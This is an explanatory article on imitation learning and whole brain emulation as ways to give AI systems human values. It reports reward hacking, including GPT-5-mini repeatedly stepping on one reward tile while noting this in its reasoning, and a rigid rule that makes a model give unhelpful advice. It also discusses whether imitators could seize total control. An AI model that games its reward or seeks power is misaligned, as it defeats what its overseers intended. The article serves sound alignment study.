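# Whole brain emulation and imitation learning as ways to give AI systems human values

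## What it means to copy human values into a machine

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act on the goals and values its designers or users intend. Most approaches describe those values to the system, either in written instructions or in a score that the system learns to raise. Imitation learning and whole brain emulation are two ways to avoid having to describe them. In imitation learning, engineers record what people do and train a system to choose the action a person would choose in the same situation. Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain as a computer model detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. Nobody can yet build such a model of a human brain, but imitation learning is already widely used, since the language models behind today's chatbots are first trained to predict human writing.

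### Why describing values is hard

In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith grant that written rules make a system predictable, make violations easy to spot and make the system harder to manipulate. But they argue that rule-writers cannot foresee every situation, and that a rule does harm when a system applies it rigidly where it no longer serves its purpose. For example, a rule might require a model to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when that advice doesn't help the person. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained to follow this rule would learn a broader and worse lesson, that protecting itself matters more than helping people.

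Before the new document appeared in January, Anthropic relied on a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response (Fortune, 2026). In the new document, Anthropic gives reasons and asks the model to use judgement. But the document is still a description of values in words, and somebody has to turn it into behaviour by training. A much longer list of rules wouldn't solve the problem either, because the safe actions open to a system are usually too many to list, as Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*.

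Reinforcement learning avoids the list by training a system to favour actions that lead to higher reward, so the designer only has to score results. But the score is also a description, a number that stands in for something people care about, and training favours whatever raises it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. Çağatan and Zhao rebuilt a classic case as a text game for language models. In their Boat Race, the agent should travel round a small circuit, and it collects reward for stepping on arrow tiles. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini received a map and a list of moves but no statement of the goal. In one run it repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile. It noted the oscillation in its written reasoning but carried on. On a hidden score for what the designers wanted, GPT-5-mini averaged 12.66, against 48.42 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking,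 which completed laps. Missing instructions explain some of this failure but probably not all. When the experimenters told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a model related to the Thinking model, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, less than half of what the Thinking model scored without instructions.

Commercial training can also give models odd habits that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how GPT-5.1 began putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors, and how its successors did so more and more. Rogero (2026) recounts the cause in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. OpenAI had built a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, the reward happened to favour answers with creatures in them, and the company then trained newer models on the resulting text.

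Copying is attractive because nobody has to explain the behavior being copied. A conscientious person at work handles thousands of cases that no rulebook covers, and mostly could not explain how. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the idea concrete in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* with a three-player game. A human called Hugh carries out a task, such as writing a clear explanatory document. An AI system called Arthur makes its own attempt, and another AI system, Eva, guesses which output came from whom. Arthur scores only when Eva mistakes its work for Hugh's, and Hugh tries to do the task in a way Arthur can match. The players need no formal measure of a good document. Training never scores Arthur on its effects in the outside world, and Hugh makes all the decisions about how to reach the goal.

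How well a system passes for Hugh is also a score, and a system can get a good score by a shortcut. Rogero cites a cautionary example from supervised learning, the family of methods that includes imitation learning. John Zech and colleagues trained a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. It learned to recognise scans from hospitals with a lot of pneumonia, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Designers who copy human values no longer have to say what is good, but they do have to make sure that the system learned the right thing from the examples.

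### Copying behaviour and copying mechanism

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, treat both parties to imitation as policies, meaning ways of picking an action given everything that has happened so far. The demonstrator is the person whose behaviour the system imitates, and the imitator is the trained system that acts in the demonstrator's place. Write $h$ for the history and $a$ for the next action. The demonstrator then has some probability $P_D(a \mid h)$ of taking each action, and the imitator has its own, $P_I(a \mid h)$. The usual training method adjusts the imitator to make this sum over the recorded steps as small as possible:

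$$-\sum_t \log P_I(a_t \mid h_t)$$

In words, the imitator should give high probability to what the demonstrator actually did.

A base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, fits the same scheme. The history is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the demonstrators are all the people who wrote the training data. Developers usually train the model further. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement learners trained to maximize reward, with a penalty for straying too far from what the purely predictive model would have done. The penalty is there because a reward that departs even rarely from what the designers want can lead to very bad outcomes. A finished chatbot is therefore an imitator modified by reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to say where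 its values came from.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap, explain the other route by separating emulation from simulation. Suppose a system has an inner state $x$ that changes under some rule $f$ as inputs $I$ arrive, and that it produces outputs $O$ from that state:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

One system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the other only if its internal states also change according to the same rules, though the states may be labelled differently. Imitation learning trains a system only to match outputs, so it doesn't require the system to reproduce those rules.

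Taken strictly, the definition of emulation would rule out brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and two chaotic systems that start out slightly different drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation would then have to do something the original person might well have done, but not exactly what she would have done.

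The difference between emulation and imitation matters for values because the same behaviour can have several explanations. Suppose a shop assistant hands in every lost wallet, either because she is honest or because she knows her manager watches the camera. If the camera was running on every recorded day, both explanations fit the record, and a system trained to imitate her could learn either motive. A faithful emulation would copy her actual motive, even if she handed in the wallets only because she was being watched.

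In principle, whole brain emulation would copy a person's values without anyone finding out how the brain holds them. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares the process to porting software, where a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without understanding the program. Sandberg and Bostrom call this an important hypothesis, but add that the builders would need a scan of the brain, the local rules by which its parts change, and, in practice, enough understanding to know which details matter.

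Emulation and imitation learning may converge. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth imagines a program that learns about a person by watching her, acts on its best guess at her interests and keeps refining that guess. In the limit, Wyeth argues, the program contains the whole person and behaves as an emulation of her. Wyeth also rejects the phrase "human values" and speaks only of aligning one system to one person. Even if one keeps the phrase, copied values always come from particular people. An emulation would have the values of the person scanned, and a base model draws on millions of writers who disagree with each other.

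### What does not count as an emulation

Here, "emulation" means the person, running as software, that whole brain emulation would produce. The economist Robin Hanson coined the short form "em" for such a person.

Many brain simulations reproduce only some properties of a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom describe several levels of success. At a low level, a model shows typical brain activity, such as the patterns of deep sleep. At a higher level, a species-generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever humans can learn. An individual emulation resembles one brain more than any other and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. Copying values requires an individual emulation, since a generic one could acquire values but would not start with any particular person's. A partial brain emulation, a working model of some of the brain's components or learning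 rules, is even further from copying values, although it may have other uses.

Brain-inspired (neuromorphic) AI borrows ideas from neuroscience without copying any person's brain. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats it as a possible, and perhaps dangerous, by-product of emulation research. Any reason to expect an emulation to keep a person's motives comes from the copying, so it does not apply to a system that shares only some design principles with brains.

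A chatbot that imitates a named person is trained on that person's letters, messages or interviews, and it matches only this outward record. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a personalised Turing test, in which people who know someone well try to tell her answers from her emulation's. A good chatbot might pass such a test for an evening. That would show that its answers were close to hers on the subjects that came up, but not what produced them. General-purpose assistants don't imitate any particular person. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude may be humanlike in many ways but is not a digital human.

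### Origins

In a 1994 essay, first published in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson guessed that computers might match the brain's raw power long before anyone could write a program with human intelligence, in which case copying brains would be the quicker way to get one. He also worried there that cheap copying would let selection reshape human values, an idea he later developed in a book, *The Age of Em*. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a workshop on the engineering, which deliberately left identity and ethics aside. Hanson took part, and Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of it. Proposals to align AI by imitating people came later, from machine learning. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, observed that imitation was already a dominant way of training, since translation systems copy translators and image classifiers copy human labellers. *Scalable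 agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gave imitation only qualified support, because demonstrations have to come from experts and even a perfect imitator is only as good as its source. It suggested that the method might serve best as an intermediate step, by supplying research assistants for other alignment work. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the most confident case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that advanced imitators would very likely not cause human extinction because they are trained to be indistinguishable from humans.

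### Three tests of value transfer

People who say that a system has "learned human values" can mean quite different things, and a pharmacist makes a convenient example.

A system passes the *prediction test* if it can predict what people value. For example, given a description of a pharmacist holding a forged prescription, it correctly answers that she will refuse to fill it. Passing requires only knowledge of people's values, which a con man also has and uses to make his living.

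A system passes the *everyday test* if it acts on those values in familiar situations. In the pharmacist's place, it would itself refuse the forged prescription and warn the customer whose two medicines don't mix, as the pharmacist does in the records.

A system passes the *power test* if it still acts on those values in new situations where it has far more power than the demonstrator had. Suppose it now allocates a whole country's medicines during an epidemic, faster than any official can check, and could secretly decide who goes without. The records from a shop counter contain no examples of how to act in that situation.

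This sort of extra power does not require superhuman insight. Hanson noted that emulations could run many times faster than a brain and copy themselves. Imitators can also outdo people by acting faster and more consistently. Exceeding human ability in other ways is harder by imitation alone. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the people it learned from, and proposes using a predictive model to predict what more capable people, whom it has never observed, would do. That might yield more ability, but the predictions would be harder to check against recorded behaviour.

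Fidelity is how closely an emulation or imitator matches the original person, and for how long. Even a perfect copy could fail the power test, because high fidelity ensures only that the system does what the pharmacist would do. She might do badly if she controlled a nation's medicines, and she has never had the chance to find out.

All three tests apply to the evidence on both routes, and a system that passes one may fail the next. Researchers can run the prediction test and the everyday test on existing systems. They cannot put a system in charge of a country as an experiment, so for the power test they have to rely on theory and much smaller experiments.

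## Imitation learning and how its errors grow

Behavioural cloning is the simplest and most widely used way to copy behaviour. Suppose engineers want a car to drive the way one careful driver does. They record what the cameras on her car see at each moment and how she steers, which gives them a long list of situations paired with actions. They then take a model, usually a neural network, that receives a situation as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. For one camera frame, it might give 0.7 to going straight, 0.2 to steering left and 0.1 to steering right.

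The loss for that frame is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the driver's actual action. If she went straight, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If she steered right, it is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. The training program adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole recording many times. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often the driver takes each action. If she turns left at some fork six times in ten, the best prediction there is 0.6 for left.

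But the loss covers only situations the demonstrator was in. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, warns that a low loss does not guarantee success once the model itself is acting.

### How one mistake leads to more

When the model drives, its own actions determine what the cameras show next. Suppose the car drifts half a metre towards the verge. The careful driver never drifted, so the recording contains no view of the road from there and no example of steering back. The model's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and a wrong action may take the car even further from the situations in the recording. Researchers call this compounding error.

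Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used two video games to show how imitation errors grow. In the first, a kart race on a track floating in space, the expert was a human player. The cloned driver kept falling off the track, and more recorded laps did not help, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained little about recovering from a mistake. In the second, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck right up against obstacles, where the expert had never been.

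Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already worked out how bad this can get. Say that the imitator picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, and that the task lasts $T$ steps. The expected number of mistakes can then grow as $T^2\varepsilon$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the imitator is completely lost from then on, it gets all the remaining $T-t+1$ steps wrong, so the expected number of wrong steps is

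$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \le T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the bound is 10 mistakes, roughly twice the actual sum of about 4.9. The bigger problem is that the number of mistakes grows faster than the length of the task. For 1,000 steps the sum is about 368, so a task ten times as long has about 75 times as many mistakes. If mistakes didn't compound, there would be $T\varepsilon$ of them, or 0.1 in 100 steps and 1 in 1,000 steps.

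Ross and Bagnell proposed two training methods that gradually hand control from the expert to the imitator. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, became more widely used. Ross and colleagues introduced it in the kart experiments. The first round is ordinary cloning. In each later round, the imitator drives, the engineers save the situations it gets into, and the expert supplies the right action for each one. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier data and retrain the imitator. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. With one of the earlier gradual methods, it still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger is still a standard remedy, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026).

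In favourable cases DAgger reduces the expected number of mistakes to order $T\varepsilon$, which is 0.1 in the example instead of 10. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the imitator meets, which may be harder to keep low than the error rate in the situations the expert meets. The more general bound on the extra cost is $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a car has drifted, the expert can steer it back, so $u$ is small. If the car has gone over a cliff, the expert can't recover it, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

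DAgger also relies on an expert who knows what to do in the situations the imitator gets into. A pharmacist can easily say how she would handle an unusual prescription, but she could only guess at how to allocate a country's medicines.

### When the errors really grow that fast

Quadratic growth is a worst case, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain cloning often does better. They assumed an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and an imitator that uses one policy for all time steps and could in principle represent the expert exactly. Under those conditions, the error from cloning with the logarithmic loss grows only linearly with the length of the task, and in general, asking the expert questions does not reduce it further. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall,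 scaled for the length of the task, did not grow as the task got longer.

People don't fit these conditions well. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when the expert's choices are partly random, though it need not occur where mistakes are easy to recover from. The assumption that the imitator could represent the expert exactly is even harder to defend when the expert is human. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) defines misspecification error as the error that remains because no setting of the model matches the expert, and notes that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. Misspecification may also be the main cause of compounding. In experiments from *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), cloning got much worse as tasks got longer, whereas earlier experiments on similar tasks, with an imitator that could match its expert,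 found little such effect. The same problem affects language models, since predicting the next piece of text is a form of behavioural cloning. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that efficient algorithms can reduce the growth of errors under misspecification, but only up to a limit.

Errors can grow even faster in physical movement. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if both the expert and the physics are smooth and stable. With separate choices, such as words, the growth is at most polynomial. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case in which an error could grow by a factor of $2^T$ over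 $T$ steps, or about a millionfold in 20 steps. Robot builders often reduce errors by having the imitator commit to several actions at a time, but the same paper proves that the imitator can get an equal reduction by choosing each action from older observations, without committing to actions in advance.

### An imitator that asks for help

All these training methods assume that the imitator can start again. In the kart game, the kart went back to the middle of the track after each fall. Cohen and colleagues point out that a sales representative who emails a client cannot start the relationship over. They designed a conservative imitator for this setting, where training never ends and some mistakes are permanent.

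The conservative imitator starts with a large set of models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each, meaning how probable that model is before any data come in. Every time the demonstrator acts, the weights shift towards the models that predicted the action well. The imitator then ranks the models by weight and keeps the plausible ones. The $n$-th model stays if its weight is at least a small fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of the top $n$:

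$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)$$

The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability.

Suppose two plausible models of a pharmacist disagree about a suspicious prescription:

| | Refuse it | Fill it | Ask the pharmacist |
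|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The imitator refuses 60% of the time, fills 10% of the time and asks 30% of the time. It asks only when the models disagree. If both models gave refusing and filling a probability of 0.5 each, the imitator would choose between them at random and never ask, because the models would agree that the pharmacist herself is unpredictable. If either model gave filling the prescription a probability of zero, the imitator would never fill it on its own.

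The imitator can still be less careful than the pharmacist. Suppose Model A is correct. The imitator fills 10% of such prescriptions itself, and the pharmacist fills a tenth of the 30% that it refers to her, which makes 13% in total, compared with 10% if she worked alone. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the proportional increase in the chance of any action at a given step is at most the fraction of the time that the imitator asks, here 30%. The method's safety therefore depends on the imitator asking rarely, and much of the mathematics goes into showing that it comes to do so.

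Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an invented travel agency. An employee picks restaurants for three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the probability of "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are $3^{12}$ (about half a million) possible models of the employee. A client leaves if they see strong evidence that the recommendations don't follow the right probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever left.

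That is about 1.5% of all steps, but most steps have no client request. In the roughly 12,300 that do, the imitator asked about 4% of the time. The example is also easy, because the true employee is always among the models and a recommendation doesn't affect which client writes next. It therefore tests the rule for asking more than it tests compounding error.

The theorems apply much more widely. The probability of asking shrinks towards zero (Theorem 1), although the questions may never stop altogether. Theorem 5 limits how likely any event can become when the imitator acts, if the event would have been very unlikely had the demonstrator acted throughout. This limit goes to zero as the original probability does. The engineers don't need to list the disasters in advance or say how bad each one would be. But the limit falls slowly. Even when the original probability is extremely small, squaring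 it cuts the limit only about eightfold.

Both theorems require the true demonstrator to be among the models, and Theorem 5 also requires the true model to stay plausible throughout. The second condition is very likely to hold if $\alpha$ is far below the true model's prior weight, but Cohen and colleagues have no general way to estimate that weight. A small $\alpha$ also makes the imitator ask the demonstrator more often. Theorem 1 bounds the sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking. If the half-million models in the travel agency start with equal weights, the bound is about $2\times10^{50}$, which is too large to be useful for a run of 32,768 steps, and the imitator did far better than the theorem guarantees.

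Scaling up the method is harder. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced it, drew a long discussion of how often a realistic version would need to query the demonstrator. One commenter imagined a set of wrong models that each predict well except at a few moments, with those moments spread out so that some models always make conflicting predictions. The imitator would then have to query the demonstrator at almost every decision, and the number of queries would be inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true model. For a model of a whole person, that weight would be astronomically small. Cohen replied that real data would eliminate most wrong models quickly, since few of them would predict an ordinary paragraph of text correctly. The commenter also doubted that the method would be computationally practical, because efficient training tends to produce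 one good model rather than a large weighted collection, and that waiting for an answer is always safe.

Some assumption about the demonstrator seems unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the demonstrator's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, their algorithm asks less and less often and still does almost as well as the demonstrator. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this with a simple rule under which the agent acts in situations close to ones the demonstrator has already advised on and asks in all others. Cohen and colleagues have also proposed a cautious principle for reinforcement learning, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", but so far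 only in theory. All these guarantees compare the imitator with the demonstrator, who may not be safe either, so they leave open whether a very capable imitator would be safe.

### Copying acts and inferring goals

Another way to learn from behaviour is to work out what the person is trying to achieve and then pursue that. This is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds good behaviour, while the inverse method starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The usual approach assumes that people mostly choose well, with some random error:

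$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\lambda\, \mathrm{EU}(s,a)}$$

Here $\mathrm{EU}(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ measures how reliably she picks the best option. The program searches for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable.

A learned reward can apply to situations where there are no recordings. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) give an example from economics, which has long used closely related methods. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for decades, so past data show little about how people would behave under a lower tax. Economists estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and used those estimates to simulate their behavior under other tax rates. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward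 with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Learning a reward could in principle help with the power test, because a system that has learned the pharmacist's goals could pursue them in a job she has never had.

People often act against their own goals. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program trained to imitate her would smoke too. A program that assumes she chooses well would conclude that she values smoking, and might buy her cigarettes to help her. Both programs could make these mistakes even while predicting very accurately when she will next smoke.

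Evans and colleagues wrote programs that allow for particular human failings as well as random error. One such failing is a bias towards the present, which makes a person take $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. In another test, someone chooses the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A standard program infers a preference for doughnuts, but the program that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the person really prefers the café. They also asked 120 people, in two groups, to rate explanations for a single route after seeing earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The group that saw Alice's route gave the highest ratings to the explanation that she had given in to temptation. The other group saw a longer route to the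 café that bypassed the doughnut shop, and favoured the explanation that the walker was avoiding temptation.

### Why behaviour does not settle what someone values

The programs of Evans and colleagues work because their designers decided beforehand which mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that these mistakes cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward $R$, which is what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into her behaviour, including any mistakes. Her behaviour is called her policy, $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

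The smoker would behave the same way whether she wants to smoke and is good at getting what she wants, hates smoking but reliably picks the action she likes least, or wants nothing and smokes by a fixed rule. Observing her more would not show which is true, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of what she would do in every situation. A system that picks the wrong reward can do serious harm, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that the loss may be at least half the worst possible loss.

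Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity. If a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ explain the behaviour, then so do the reversed reward $-R$ and a planner that reverses its reward before using it. This second explanation needs only a few extra symbols, so it is about as simple as the first, yet it gets everything the person wants backwards. The absurd explanations may even be simpler than the true one, because a realistic account of human error needs a lot of detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will then pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, without proof, that the absurd explanations may be simpler than the true one, and their results on simplicity depend on measuring it in a reasonable programming language.

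They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot get these from observation. People must share many such assumptions already, since they routinely judge each other's motives and often agree. Asking the smoker what she wants doesn't remove the need for them, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret. It helps only if the system assumes that people are mostly sincere and well informed about their own wishes. That is probably a good assumption in most cases, but somebody still has to put it in.

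Behavioural cloning avoids this problem because it doesn't separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes. As a result, it copies both. If a pharmacist gets careless at the end of a long shift, her imitator would get careless at the same hour, even though it doesn't get tired.

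## Whether a perfect imitator of humans would be safe

An imitator that copies people's mistakes along with their aims might still be safe in one important respect, because hardly anyone wants humanity to die out. Cohen and Hutter build their case on this. Their paper, which *AI Magazine* published in November 2025, is about pure imitators, which learn only to predict what a person would do and then do it. The argument runs as follows:

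1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, meaning enough control to leave everyone else defenceless.
2. Very few people who did gain it would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took total control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.
4. Advanced imitators will probably imitate people well.
5. An advanced imitator would therefore be very unlikely to do this.

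Training aims for this kind of close resemblance, so Cohen and Hutter want anyone who predicts disaster to show, step by step, how training would fail to achieve it. Their demand is reasonable only if the premises hold.

### What people would do with total power

In a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has ever controlled humanity because nobody has ever been able to. The historical record is therefore evidence about human ability, and many people might still be willing to take over if they could. Barnett wrote that there is "zero data" on what a person would do if she suddenly had that much power. The power test raises the same problem for the pharmacist's imitator.

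Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper there, replied that few people want so much power. He argued that someone with $10 million would rather invest it safely than gamble on reaching $10 trillion. He added that people tend to gain power gradually, so a good imitator would avoid sudden leaps. Barnett answered that people rise gradually because they have no faster way. He would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take $10 trillion without others' consent, assuming they could keep and spend it.

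Both men were guessing, but Barnett's guess seems closer to what happens when people get unusual power. *Current ML systems, like LLMs, probably possess primitive agency at best* cites the history of autocracy as evidence that giving a human-like mind far more power than anyone else almost always turns out badly. Most dictators fought hard for the job, so they are not a random sample, and an average person might do better. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a good imitator of humans would turn down power.

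The premise about extinction is more plausible. As Grilo pointed out, a ruler who wiped out humanity would kill her own family and friends and leave nobody to admire her. Barnett was also fairly confident that most people would not want extinction, though he stressed that this was an extrapolation. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that some people, such as radical environmentalists and religious extremists, do want it, or at least want most people dead. Grilo thought that few of them would carry it out, and that such groups would not train the most powerful models.

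A base model learns from all sorts of writers, including some who would accept human extinction. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would accept it, and that a million copies of a system each imitate a different person picked at random. About a hundred copies would then share that attitude. This is much less worrying than one all-powerful imitator of the wrong person, because none of the hundred would have total control and the other 999,900 could oppose them. Designers still have to care whom the system imitates.

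Barnett agrees that imitation is probably safe, but for a different reason. He doubts that it would produce systems powerful enough to take over. Cohen and Hutter say something similar about an imitator that writes a story in which an AI conquers the world. No human author knows a plan that would really work, so a good imitation of a human author's story wouldn't contain one either. This kind of safety comes from weakness, which would make almost any AI system safe, and Barnett thinks it unwise to rely on it in the long run.

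### How good the imitation has to be

The premise that advanced imitators imitate well is harder to assess than it looks, because an imitator can score almost perfectly and still do something no person would do. If at every step it gives a one-in-a-billion probability to a harmful action that its demonstrators would never take, its average loss rises by about a billionth, which is far too little to notice. But over a trillion steps, it would take that action about a thousand times.

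Isolated slips like these could do damage, but they would not cause a takeover, which needs a long series of well-chosen actions. If the slips were independent, the chance of even ten in a row would be one in $10^{90}$. The conservative imitator would in theory limit the chance of such disasters, but for an ordinary imitator the danger depends on whether something inside the system could coordinate its departures from human behaviour. Most of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter reject are meant to show that such coordination is possible.

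### Why predicting people is harder than being one

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a system trained on human writing could become more intelligent than the people who produced that writing, and would not have to think anything like them. GPTs, the family of language models that includes OpenAI's GPT-4, are trained to predict text, and predicting a text can require far more skill than writing it did.

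For example, suppose a web page contains many lines like "8633 = 89 × 97", each made by multiplying two prime numbers. Anyone can write more lines that look just like the originals in the same way. But a system that has seen only "8633 =" and has to predict the rest must find the two factors. A computer can multiply primes hundreds of digits long in an instant, but factoring the product is vastly harder.

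An imitator is *sampling* when it produces a convincing action, and it is doing *prediction* when it assigns the right probabilities to what comes next. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* explains why training an imitator usually requires prediction. A person in a rich situation could do a huge number of things, so a sampled action will rarely match what she did, and a mismatch doesn't show that the sampled action was unlikely for her. The loss therefore depends on the probability that the imitator gave to her actual action.

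A program that simulates her, random choices included, would produce one plausible action per run. To estimate that some action has a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would need many thousands of runs. It would also have to discard every run that didn't match what she had already done. If she had made five earlier choices with ten equally likely options each, only one run in 100,000 would match. More efficient methods exist, but Wyeth notes that they tend to run into the same difficulty when there are many possibilities.

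If a demonstrator is deterministic, she can do only one thing in any given situation, so one run of a simulation of her gives her action with probability 1. The simulation is then also a perfect predictor, and training doesn't favour anything more intelligent. This only works if the imitator has all the information that determines her choice. The maker of the web page may follow a fixed rule for picking primes, but a system that sees only their product can't run that rule. Text leaves out most of what goes on in a person's head, so Wyeth suggests also giving the imitator recordings from the demonstrator's brain.

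Much of the text on the internet also records events that its writers didn't understand. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter, borrows an example from Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors can record that patients with a new disease had first a cough and later a fever without knowing how the disease behaves. A system that must predict the fever from the earlier notes does better if it works that out.

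Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to human error. An actress who knows someone well enough to predict his mistakes can act them out without being prone to them herself. Yudkowsky concludes that a very good predictor of people would probably not think as people do.

### The replies to Yudkowsky

Most of Yudkowsky's critics accept that human ability is not the upper limit for predicting text, but disagree about what this implies for real systems. Paul Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky, agreed that a good enough predictor would become much smarter than a human and would think very differently. But he doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction is much evidence about a system that is nowhere near perfect. For example, in a game of rock paper scissors where each player sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the encryption. In one sense this makes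 the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a program that wins a third of the time has done nothing impressive.

Christiano proposed a way to test how much of a model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. The model is asked to predict how a news story will turn out and, separately, to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps of human thought. Christiano believed that each method was better in some ways, but that copying human steps was more useful for most economically important work. He also expected AI to transform the world long before models became so capable that copying those steps no longer helped.

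Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected to Yudkowsky's statement that it is "naked mathematical truth" that a GPT's task is harder than being a human. Human brains also try to predict what their senses will register, and that task has no upper limit either. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel, using a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by correcting its own predictions. Kulveit thinks the important question is how a system with limited resources allocates them. Some human errors are systematic, and copying the process that causes them is often the most efficient way to predict them. Others are random, like lottery numbers, so a sensible system would put little effort into predicting them. On this view, training could produce human-like thinking in some areas and very alien thinking in others.

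A commenter called titotal applied the argument to chess. A system trained only on human games might understand the world champion's play brilliantly, but a program built to win, such as Stockfish, would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that much depends on the order of information in a text. If every game record gave the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could be told that White wins and might then play White better than any human. Titotal couldn't rule this out, but pointed out that such a system would still be matching patterns in human games.

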